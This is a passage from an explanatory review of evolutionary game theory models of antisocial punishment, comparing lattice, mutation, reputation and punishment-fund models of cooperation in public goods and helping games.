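| Along a straight edge | 5.80 and 4.20 | 5.17 and 2.80 | 3.77 and 2.17 |
| At the corner of a block of cooperators | 2.80 and 3.00 | 1.72 and 2.00 | −0.68 and 1.55 |

Cooperators do well along a straight edge because they have other cooperators behind them, but at a corner they face defectors on two sides. Non-punishing defectors earn only slightly more than the punisher there, while antisocial defectors earn 2.23 more because they outnumber the cooperators and can fine them from both sides. Random copying makes boundaries ragged, which creates many such corners.

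Non-punishing defectors (D-NNN) earn more than antisocial punishers (D-PNN) when both are near cooperators, because imposing fines lowers the punishers' own payoff. The advantage is 0.63 along the straight edge and 0.45 at the corner. Non-punishing defectors are thus second-order free-riders on antisocial punishment, and they displace the antisocial punishers closest to the cooperators.

This produces a thin layer of D-NNN players between the pro-social punishers (C-NPN) and the antisocial punishers (D-PNN). The layer spreads into the D-PNN players while C-NPN players replace it from behind. Once the D-PNN players are gone, C-NPN players replace the rest of the layer.

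Szolnoki and Perc showed this by placing two blocks of pro-social punishers among antisocial defectors. The smaller block started inside a thin protective ring of non-punishing defectors and grew until it filled the lattice. The larger block had no such ring and shrank.

A higher cost of punishment can therefore help cooperation, since it widens D-NNN's advantage over D-PNN. If this cost is too low, antisocial punishers either win or persist in a cycle in which D-PNN beats C-NPN, C-NPN beats D-NNN, and D-NNN beats D-PNN near cooperators. If it is too high relative to the fine, C-NPN can no longer beat D-NNN and all cooperators disappear.

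Cooperators therefore need the protective layer when r is too low for them to survive through clustering alone. Szolnoki and Perc demonstrated this protection at r = 3.0. They also state that a lower r only requires higher fines for a given cost, and that there is no lower limit on r below which punishment must fail.

### Why the results differ

The following table compares the three models.

| | Rand, Armao and colleagues | Powers and colleagues | Szolnoki and Perc |
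|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Lattice | Temporary groups, mixed inside | Lattice with overlapping groups |
| Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game | Public goods game |
| What payoffs affect | Survival | Reproduction | Who copies whom |
| Starting point | Defectors, with cooperative mutants | Four strategies, equally common | Four strategies, equally common |
| Effect of antisocial punishment | Stops cooperators from invading | Reduces the group sizes that allow cooperation | Harmful mainly when r is low and punishment is cheap |

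The update rule alone does not seem to explain why the two lattice models disagree. When Szolnoki and Perc repeated their simulation with viability updating, the population developed the same way, but more slowly and with more ragged boundaries. However, they used the same four strategies as before, which do not include D-PPN, the strategy that viability updating favoured in Armao's analysis. In their main example the fine is only 2.2 times its cost, which is too low for indiscriminate punishment to be advantageous under Armao's condition with four neighbours. Leaving out D-PPN could change the result if the cost were lower relative to the fine.

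The starting population matters more. A cooperative mutant in a population made up entirely of D-PNN has no non-punishing defectors around it to separate it from its punishers. Szolnoki and Perc start with plenty of D-NNN and ask which strategy eventually wins. The two results do not contradict each other, because cooperators may fail to invade a population of only antisocial punishers yet win when all three types are present from the start.

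Rand and colleagues found that results were sensitive to starting proportions, which Szolnoki and Perc attribute to the small size of the lattice Rand and colleagues used. In Szolnoki and Perc's example, almost all the cooperators vanished at first, even on a lattice of 640,000 players. The outcome depended on a single small cluster of pro-social punishers that survived by chance among non-punishing defectors. Some cases needed lattices of more than 30 million players.

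This objection is fair if the aim is to find the outcome in an unlimited population, where a favourable cluster will form somewhere. It is less persuasive for human communities, because in a village of a few hundred people the last cooperator may well disappear before such a cluster can form. The small-population result would then apply.

The groups in Powers and colleagues' model have no internal boundaries where a protective layer could form. D-NNN still does better than D-PNN because it saves the cost of fines, but its success does not shelter any particular cooperators. The groups also dissolve regularly, so pro-social punishers cannot keep the neighbours who protect them. Szolnoki and Perc say their mechanism requires limited and stable connections, though not necessarily a square lattice.

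Salahshour found that when players on a lattice punished through common funds, local interaction favoured pro-social over antisocial funds but could make it harder for either kind to become established.

### Mutation on a lattice

Mutation threatens clusters of cooperators because it can place a defector in the middle of one. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) tested how much mutation a lattice population could withstand. Their model included cooperators and defectors who don't punish (C-NNN and D-NNN), and cooperators and defectors who punish defectors (C-NPN and D-NPN). None of these strategies punishes cooperators.

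Without mutation or punishment, cooperators on this lattice survive only if r is above 3.74. Helbing and colleagues set r to 3.5 and set both the fine and the cost of punishing to 0.6, values that allowed pro-social punishers to take over. Mutation rates up to about 0.001 hardly changed this outcome. At about 0.01, defectors quickly became almost the whole population, because mutation broke up the clusters and made the lattice behave more like a mixed population. As the rate approached 1, the four strategies became equally common.

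By contrast, frequent mutation helps cooperation in a mixed population where nobody punishes cooperators. On the lattice, pro-social punishers already benefit from clustering, and mutation rates around 0.01 remove that benefit.

Very rare mutation sped up the spread of punishment without changing the final result. Helbing and colleagues started one simulation with 60 per cent pro-social punishers, 40 per cent ordinary cooperators and no defectors. Without mutation, their shares barely changed over thousands of rounds because there was nobody to punish. A mutation rate of one in a million, or two to three mutations per round on a lattice of 2.56 million players, let the punishers take over quickly.

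The mutants that mattered were defectors, which spread easily through ordinary cooperators, the second-order free-riders, but could not displace punishers. Punishers then replaced the defectors in the areas they had taken.

It is uncertain whether this would still happen if mutants could also punish cooperators. A D-PNN mutant inside a cluster of pro-social punishers would have no layer of non-punishing defectors around it, and Szolnoki and Perc found that D-PNN beats C-NPN in direct competition at low r. Mutation would also supply D-NNN players, who could outcompete the D-PNN mutant. The outcome would probably depend on how quickly D-NNN players appeared nearby.

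### Punishing the neighbours' neighbours

*Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) varies how far punishment reaches. Players on a lattice played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their eight nearest neighbours. Under direct punishment, they could fine defectors among those eight. Under indirect punishment, they could fine only defectors among the sixteen players one step further out, which protects their neighbours instead of themselves.

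In this model too, punishers target only defectors, even when they defect themselves. The model therefore shows how distance affects pro-social punishment but does not test whether cooperators can withstand antisocial punishment.

Indirect punishment worked better than direct punishment only when both the fine and the cost of imposing it were low. In the harder of the two games that Wen and colleagues studied, cooperation disappeared without punishment. With a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment if it cost less than 0.04, and full cooperation if it cost less than 0.02. But cooperation disappeared when indirect punishment cost more than 0.1, while direct punishment sustained it up to a cost of 0.15.

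When punishers can fine at a distance, more of them can reach a defector at the edge of their cluster. But each punisher also has more targets and pays for each one. When fines are expensive, this extra cost outweighs the benefit, and many fines fall on defectors away from the boundary, where they do little to protect the cluster.

Letting players punish from farther away could be more dangerous if defectors could fine cooperators. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, a layer of non-punishing defectors protects cooperators partly by keeping antisocial punishers at a distance. If those punishers could fine players two steps away, a layer one player thick would no longer keep cooperators out of reach, although the non-punishing defectors would still avoid the cost of imposing fines.

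## Can reputation or shared institutions remove antisocial punishment?

In nearly all the models so far, players know nothing about one another before they decide whether to contribute. Fines affect which strategies spread, but nobody contributes in order to avoid one. Reputation and visible institutions let players respond to the punishment they expect.

### What a reputation for punishing is worth

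Christian Hilbe and Arne Traulsen studied whether reputation can remove antisocial punishment in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders, anti-social punishment or spite* (2012). In their model, one player can help another at a cost, and the other can respond with a fine. Players may fine those who refuse to help, those who help, both or neither, so antisocial punishers can fine just as pro-social ones can. Sometimes a player knows how the other has punished before. Opportunists use this knowledge to help only partners who would fine them for refusing.

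Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the partner b = 3, while a fine takes β = 1.5 and costs γ = 0.5. An opportunist who knows that the partner fines refusals will help, because refusing would cost more. The partner gains 3 and has nobody to fine. An opportunist who knows nothing about the partner may refuse, and the partner then pays 0.5 to impose the fine. If q is the chance that the opportunist knows, punishing refusals pays when

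$$q\,b > (1-q)\,\gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{\gamma}{b+\gamma}.$$

With these numbers, it pays if opportunists know the punisher's record more than one time in seven.

A reputation for fining helpers has no such benefit, because it gives opportunists another reason to refuse. The punisher also still loses payoff by fining anyone who helps without knowing that reputation. Salahshour counts this model among the few that had already solved the problem of antisocial punishment. But the benefit of reputation depends on opportunists, since players who always help or always refuse ignore it. Where nobody helps, a readiness to fine helpers does not lower a player's payoff and can still spread by drift.

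People must also be able to see who punishes. Punishment was anonymous in Pleasant and Barclay's experiment, so players could fine the best cooperators to improve their standing relative to a rival without damaging their own reputation.

### Reputations based on contributing

*Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, by Shirsendu Podder, Simone Righi and Francesca Pancotto (2021), uses a different kind of reputation, based only on a player's last move in the game. Punishing a cooperator therefore doesn't harm the punisher's reputation, yet antisocial punishment still almost disappears.

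The players meet in groups of five, which stay together for an average of 11 rounds. Cooperating always earns a reputation of 1, while a social norm determines whether defecting and opting out earn 0 or −1. Some strategies ignore reputation. Others respond to the average reputation of the other four members, for example by cooperating if it is above 0 and opting out otherwise. Combining the 11 rules for playing the game with the eight rules for punishing gives 88 strategies.

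Without reputation or punishment, players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. Punishment alone lowered this figure. Reputation alone raised it to about 40 per cent, but only under a norm that rated defectors below loners. With both, cooperation became the most common move under three of the four norms.

The next table helps explain the exception by showing what a player who cooperates only when the average is above 0 would do in two groups. One contains a cooperator and three defectors, and the other a cooperator and three loners.

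| Norm | Defector's reputation | Loner's reputation | With three defectors | With three loners | Cooperation when punishment is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Defector | −1 | 0 | Opts out | Cooperates | Highest |
| Anti-Neither | 0 | 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | High |
| Anti-Both | −1 | −1 | Opts out | Opts out | High |
| Anti-Loner | 0 | −1 | Cooperates | Opts out | Low, mostly loners |

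At r = 3, two cooperators earn 2 each if the other three players opt out, but only 0.2 each if the other three defect. Opting out pays 1. The Anti-Defector norm therefore leads players to the better choice in both groups, and the Anti-Loner norm leads them to the worse one. Under the Anti-Neither norm, players can't tell defectors from loners, and more of them punish defectors to compensate.

Conditional cooperators can also avoid antisocial punishment. Fines depend on the move a player actually makes, so a conditional cooperator who opts out among loners is treated as a loner. It escapes the fines that would eliminate an unconditional cooperator, and can become more common by drift. If a mutant cooperator then raises a group's average reputation above 0, the conditional cooperators in that group start contributing together.

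Once cooperation is common, players who punish cooperators have many people to fine, and each fine lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1 in this model. A defector among four cooperators earns 2.4 from the game but spends 4 on fining them. A pro-social punisher in the same group fines only the defector and spends 1. Podder and colleagues found that mutants of every punishing type were soon replaced by players who punished nobody, but that those who punished defectors or loners lasted longer.

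The set of strategies slightly favours cooperation. Podder and colleagues kept the set manageable by leaving out rules they considered counterintuitive, such as cooperating only among defectors. In a group with a good reputation, five of the 11 remaining rules lead a player to cooperate and three to defect. In a group with a bad reputation, only one leads to cooperation, so this imbalance can't create cooperation by itself, but it may help maintain it. Podder and colleagues also assume that players know everyone else's reputation without error and give up no payoff to learn it.

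Reputation is a doubtful explanation for why Pancotto's experiments in Italian towns found no significant antisocial punishment. Podder and colleagues suggest it because participants knew they were playing with people from the same area, but low contributors were still more likely than others to punish full contributors. Russian villagers who knew many of the people at their session also lost a large share of their earnings when punishment was allowed.

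### Defectors can organise too

People may also punish jointly, which reduces the burden on each punisher. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model by Robert Boyd and colleagues in which group members signal that they are willing to punish defectors, and act only if enough others signal too.

Only cooperators could coordinate in that model. McCabe and Rand (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, gave defectors the same ability. Coordinated pro-social punishers could still invade a population of defectors who did not punish, but not a population of coordinated antisocial punishers. McCabe and Rand conclude that punishment gives neither side a competitive advantage when both can use it.

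This result concerns newcomers entering an established population and leaves open how often defectors would organise against cooperators in the first place. In a population without cooperators, defectors who signalled their willingness to punish would have nobody to punish. If signalling still reduced their payoffs, defectors who did not signal would do better, and coordinated antisocial punishment would be hard to maintain.

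### Funds that players can see

In García and Traulsen's 2019 model of punishment funds, it makes a large difference whether players can see an institution before deciding whether to contribute. Each player first chooses to support a fund that fines defectors, one that fines cooperators, both, or neither. Supporting a fund costs 0.7. For each supporter, the pro-social fund takes 1.5 from every defector, and the antisocial fund takes 1.5 from every cooperator.

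A player may then see no fund, only the pro-social fund, only the antisocial fund, or both. A strategy specifies whether to contribute in each of these four situations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules. Combining these rules with the four choices about support gives 64 strategies, and the option to stay out makes 65.

When players cannot see the funds, they can't base their contributions on them, so only nine strategies remain. In this case, as described earlier, antisocial funds lower cooperation slightly, although their supporters never become common.

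When players can see the funds, supporting the pro-social one can pay. Suppose that one supporter joins four opportunists, who contribute only if they see a fund that fines defectors. The supporter spends 0.7 on the fund and 1 on its own contribution. The other four now contribute, and the supporter receives 3 from them, leaving a profit of 1.3. Without the fund, nobody would contribute and everyone would earn nothing. (In this version of the game, contributors receive no share of their own contribution.)

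Opportunists do even better when someone else pays for the fund, so neither type eliminates the other. If x is the share of opportunists, their average payoff is (r − 1)c(1 − x^(n−1)), because they earn nothing in groups without a supporter. Supporters always earn (r − 1)c − γ, where γ is now the cost of supporting the fund. The two payoffs are equal when

$$x^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{(r-1)c}\right)^{1/(n-1)} = 0.35^{1/4} \approx 0.77.$$

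About 23 per cent of players therefore support the fund, so 73 per cent of groups (1 − 0.77⁵) have at least one supporter and cooperate. García and Traulsen's simulations with all 65 strategies produced the same figures.

A supporter of an antisocial fund cannot recover what it puts into the fund this way, because seeing the fund gives opportunists no reason to contribute. In a group that also has a pro-social fund, a lone antisocial supporter earns at most 0.8, which is the 3 it receives from the others minus 0.7 for its own fund and a fine of 1.5. In any other group, it loses 0.7. Its average payoff is less than 0.3, while the established players earn 1.3.

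The result still holds if a fund needs two supporters instead of one. About 43 per cent of players then support the fund, and 72 per cent of groups have one. The result also holds without loners. When everyone defects and there are no funds, players who would contribute if they saw a pro-social fund earn the same as everyone else, so they can become common by drift.

The model assumes that funds always work as intended. García and Traulsen note that it leaves out corruption, and that real antisocial institutions may have different costs and fines from pro-social ones. For example, an official who took bribes to overlook defectors would weaken the link between seeing the fund and expecting a fine.

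### Rival funds that also punish non-payers

Salahshour also let cooperators and defectors fund punishment on equal terms. After groups of nine play the public goods game, each cooperator can pay 1 into a fund against defectors, and each defector can pay 1 into a fund against cooperators. Each fund is multiplied by a factor ρ and then spent on fines. A share 1 − α is used to fine the opposing type, and the remaining α is used to fine players of the fund's own type who did not pay into it.

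Each fund has a fixed budget, so a lone offender bears the whole fine. With ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, a cooperator who refuses to pay while eight others do saves 1 and loses 8 × 5 × 0.5 = 20. A defector who refuses to pay into the antisocial fund while eight others do saves and loses the same amounts. Either fund is therefore very stable once everyone on its side pays.

Fining non-payers is also necessary for a fund to become established. Salahshour started with equal numbers of paying and non-paying cooperators and defectors. At that point, a non-payer saves 1 by not paying but loses an average of about 0.9αρ in fines from its own side, so paying is better on average only if αρ is above about 1.1. But if α is close to 1, hardly any money is left to punish the other side, and neither fund succeeds.

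Which fund wins depends mainly on the returns. When ρ is high and r is low, antisocial payers take over. Pro-social payers take over at higher r, and the r they need falls as ρ rises. The outcome also depends on the cost of joining. The antisocial fund wins if this cost is very low, and neither fund wins if it is very high. Pro-social funds do best when joining costs about as much as contributing to the public good.

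The success of pro-social funds when r is below 9 also depends on how the model turns payoffs into fitness. At the start, both sides lose the same amount in fines, and defectors earn more on average because they do not contribute. Rand and Nowak's model averages a player's payoff over all possible groups before calculating fitness, and this would put defectors ahead. Salahshour's model instead calculates fitness from the payoff in one group, using an exponential function that gives extra weight to unusually high payoffs.

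This favours cooperators. In a group with many cooperators, everyone receives a large return, but cooperators receive few fines and defectors receive heavy ones. With r = 5, ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, paying defectors start with an average payoff 0.44 higher than paying cooperators', but Salahshour's equations give the defectors an average fitness of about 1.3, compared with 1.7 for the cooperators. Pro-social funds might therefore do much worse if players met many groups before others decided whom to copy.

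The starting population also matters. When r is below 9, a population of non-paying defectors, of antisocial payers or of pro-social payers is stable. Mutation keeps small numbers of the other types present, but in a large mixed population it is too rare to move the majority from one state to another. A population that starts with only non-paying defectors will therefore stay that way. Salahshour argues that punishment can evolve without help from another mechanism, but the model starts with each type at a quarter of the population and does not explain how punishers first became that common.

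Local interaction favours the pro-social fund over the antisocial one. In *The evolution of punishing institutions*, Salahshour (2020) simulates players on a lattice, each with eight neighbours. With ρ = 5, pro-social payers won when r was only 1.9. But at r = 1.2, where the public good was almost worthless, antisocial payers took over once ρ reached about 4.7.

In one lattice simulation, with r = 2.2 and ρ = 3.2, antisocial payers spread first. Non-paying defectors then displaced them, and pro-social payers displaced the non-paying defectors. Szolnoki and Perc found the same sequence with individual fines, so free-riding on antisocial punishment can protect cooperators whether punishers act individually or share a fund.

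Salahshour tried another version in which the fund returns unused money to its payers. This made both kinds of fund easier to establish, even without fines for non-payers. However, it also removed much of the original problem, because an antisocial fund becomes a profitable investment and punishing cooperators is incidental to it. When there is nobody to fine, each payer puts in 1 and gets back ρ, so with ρ = 5 a group of antisocial payers earns 4 each without producing any public good.

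### Defectors as a shield

Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, give defectors a more lasting role in protecting cooperation. Their model has three strategies. One always helps, another never does, and the third, the integrated reciprocator, follows these rules:

1. If someone helped it in the previous round, it helps its next partner, whatever that partner's reputation.
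2. If nobody did, it helps a partner with a good reputation and fines a partner with a bad one.

Only players who follow these rules exactly have a good reputation. Players who help everyone have a bad one whenever the population includes defectors, because they also help players who don't deserve it.

If z is the share of reciprocators and everyone else defects, reciprocators earn more than defectors by

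$$(b+\beta)\,z(1-z) \;-\; c\,z(2-z) \;-\; \gamma\,(1-z)^2.$$

The first term covers the extra help reciprocators receive and the fines they avoid, the second is the cost of helping, and the third is the cost of fining.

With the numbers from the earlier helping example, the total is positive when z is between about 0.18 and 0.70. Reciprocators die out if they start below about 18 per cent. If they start above that level, they settle at about 70 per cent, and defectors make up the rest.

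Without punishment, reciprocators settle at 50 per cent but can spread from any starting share. Punishment therefore makes cooperation more common once it is established but harder to start. It also raises the average payoff from 0.75 to about 1.13, even after the cost of fines.

Sasaki and Uchida argue that the remaining defectors keep antisocial punishers from spreading. An antisocial punisher would have a bad reputation, so reciprocators would help and fine it exactly as they do a defector. But it would also give up some of its payoff to fine other players, so it would earn less than a defector and be outcompeted.

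The argument holds under the model's assumptions, but the model's three strategies don't include antisocial punishers, so it doesn't show what happens when they are common. Under universal defection, the other stable outcome, a readiness to fine helpers could spread by drift and make it harder for reciprocators to return. Sasaki and Uchida also consider a small payoff reduction for following any complicated rule, which would put antisocial punishers at a disadvantage under universal defection too. In the example, the mixture of reciprocators and defectors survives if this reduction is below about 0.27.

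Sasaki and Uchida's reputation system is much more demanding than the one Podder and colleagues used. People must know whether a player received help in the previous round, whom the player met next and what that person's reputation was, and they must all reach the same judgement. The model does not include mistakes in these judgements.

### Equal powers and mutation rates

Models of the proposed remedies differ in how far they allow antisocial types to compete and in how much mutation they include. The last column of the table gives the mutation rate times the population size. Values well below 1 mean mutation is rare, and values well above 1 mean it is frequent.

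| Model | Powers of antisocial types | Mutation rate u | Population N | Nu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podder and colleagues | Same costs and fines; half of the strategies punish cooperators | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| García and Traulsen (2019) | Same costs and fines | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Salahshour, mixed population | Same costs and fines, but only defectors can pay into the antisocial fund | 0.001 for each of two decisions | 10,000 | 10 for each decision |
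| Sasaki and Uchida | No antisocial punishers in the model | None | Infinite | – |

A mutation rate of 0.001 has very different effects in the second and third models. García and Traulsen's small population is close to the rare-mutation limit. In Salahshour's population, about 20 players each generation change one of their two decisions by mutation, so every strategy is nearly always present. Salahshour did not test how varying the rate affects which fund wins.

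Some recent work still leaves out antisocial punishers. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, found that punishment by other players promoted cooperation more strongly than rewards did. But their punishers can fine only defectors, so the comparison does not show whether punishment would still have this advantage if defectors could punish too. Their institution is also outside the game and cannot die out, whereas the funds described above last only if players keep paying for them.

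Podder and colleagues' model is the only one in the table that combines frequent mutation with every kind of punisher, and its level of cooperation falls when mutation is rarer. Mutation introduces pro-social punishers, who restrain defectors even though their strategy does not last. It introduces antisocial punishers just as often, but conditional cooperators can leave a bad group.

Visible funds might work less well under frequent mutation, because they rely on opportunists who contribute when they see a pro-social fund. If mutation were so frequent that all 65 strategies were equally common, half of the participants would contribute whatever funds they saw. Supporting a pro-social fund would then not change the average contribution, so its supporters would pay 0.7 for no benefit. How much mutation a visible fund can withstand is still unknown.
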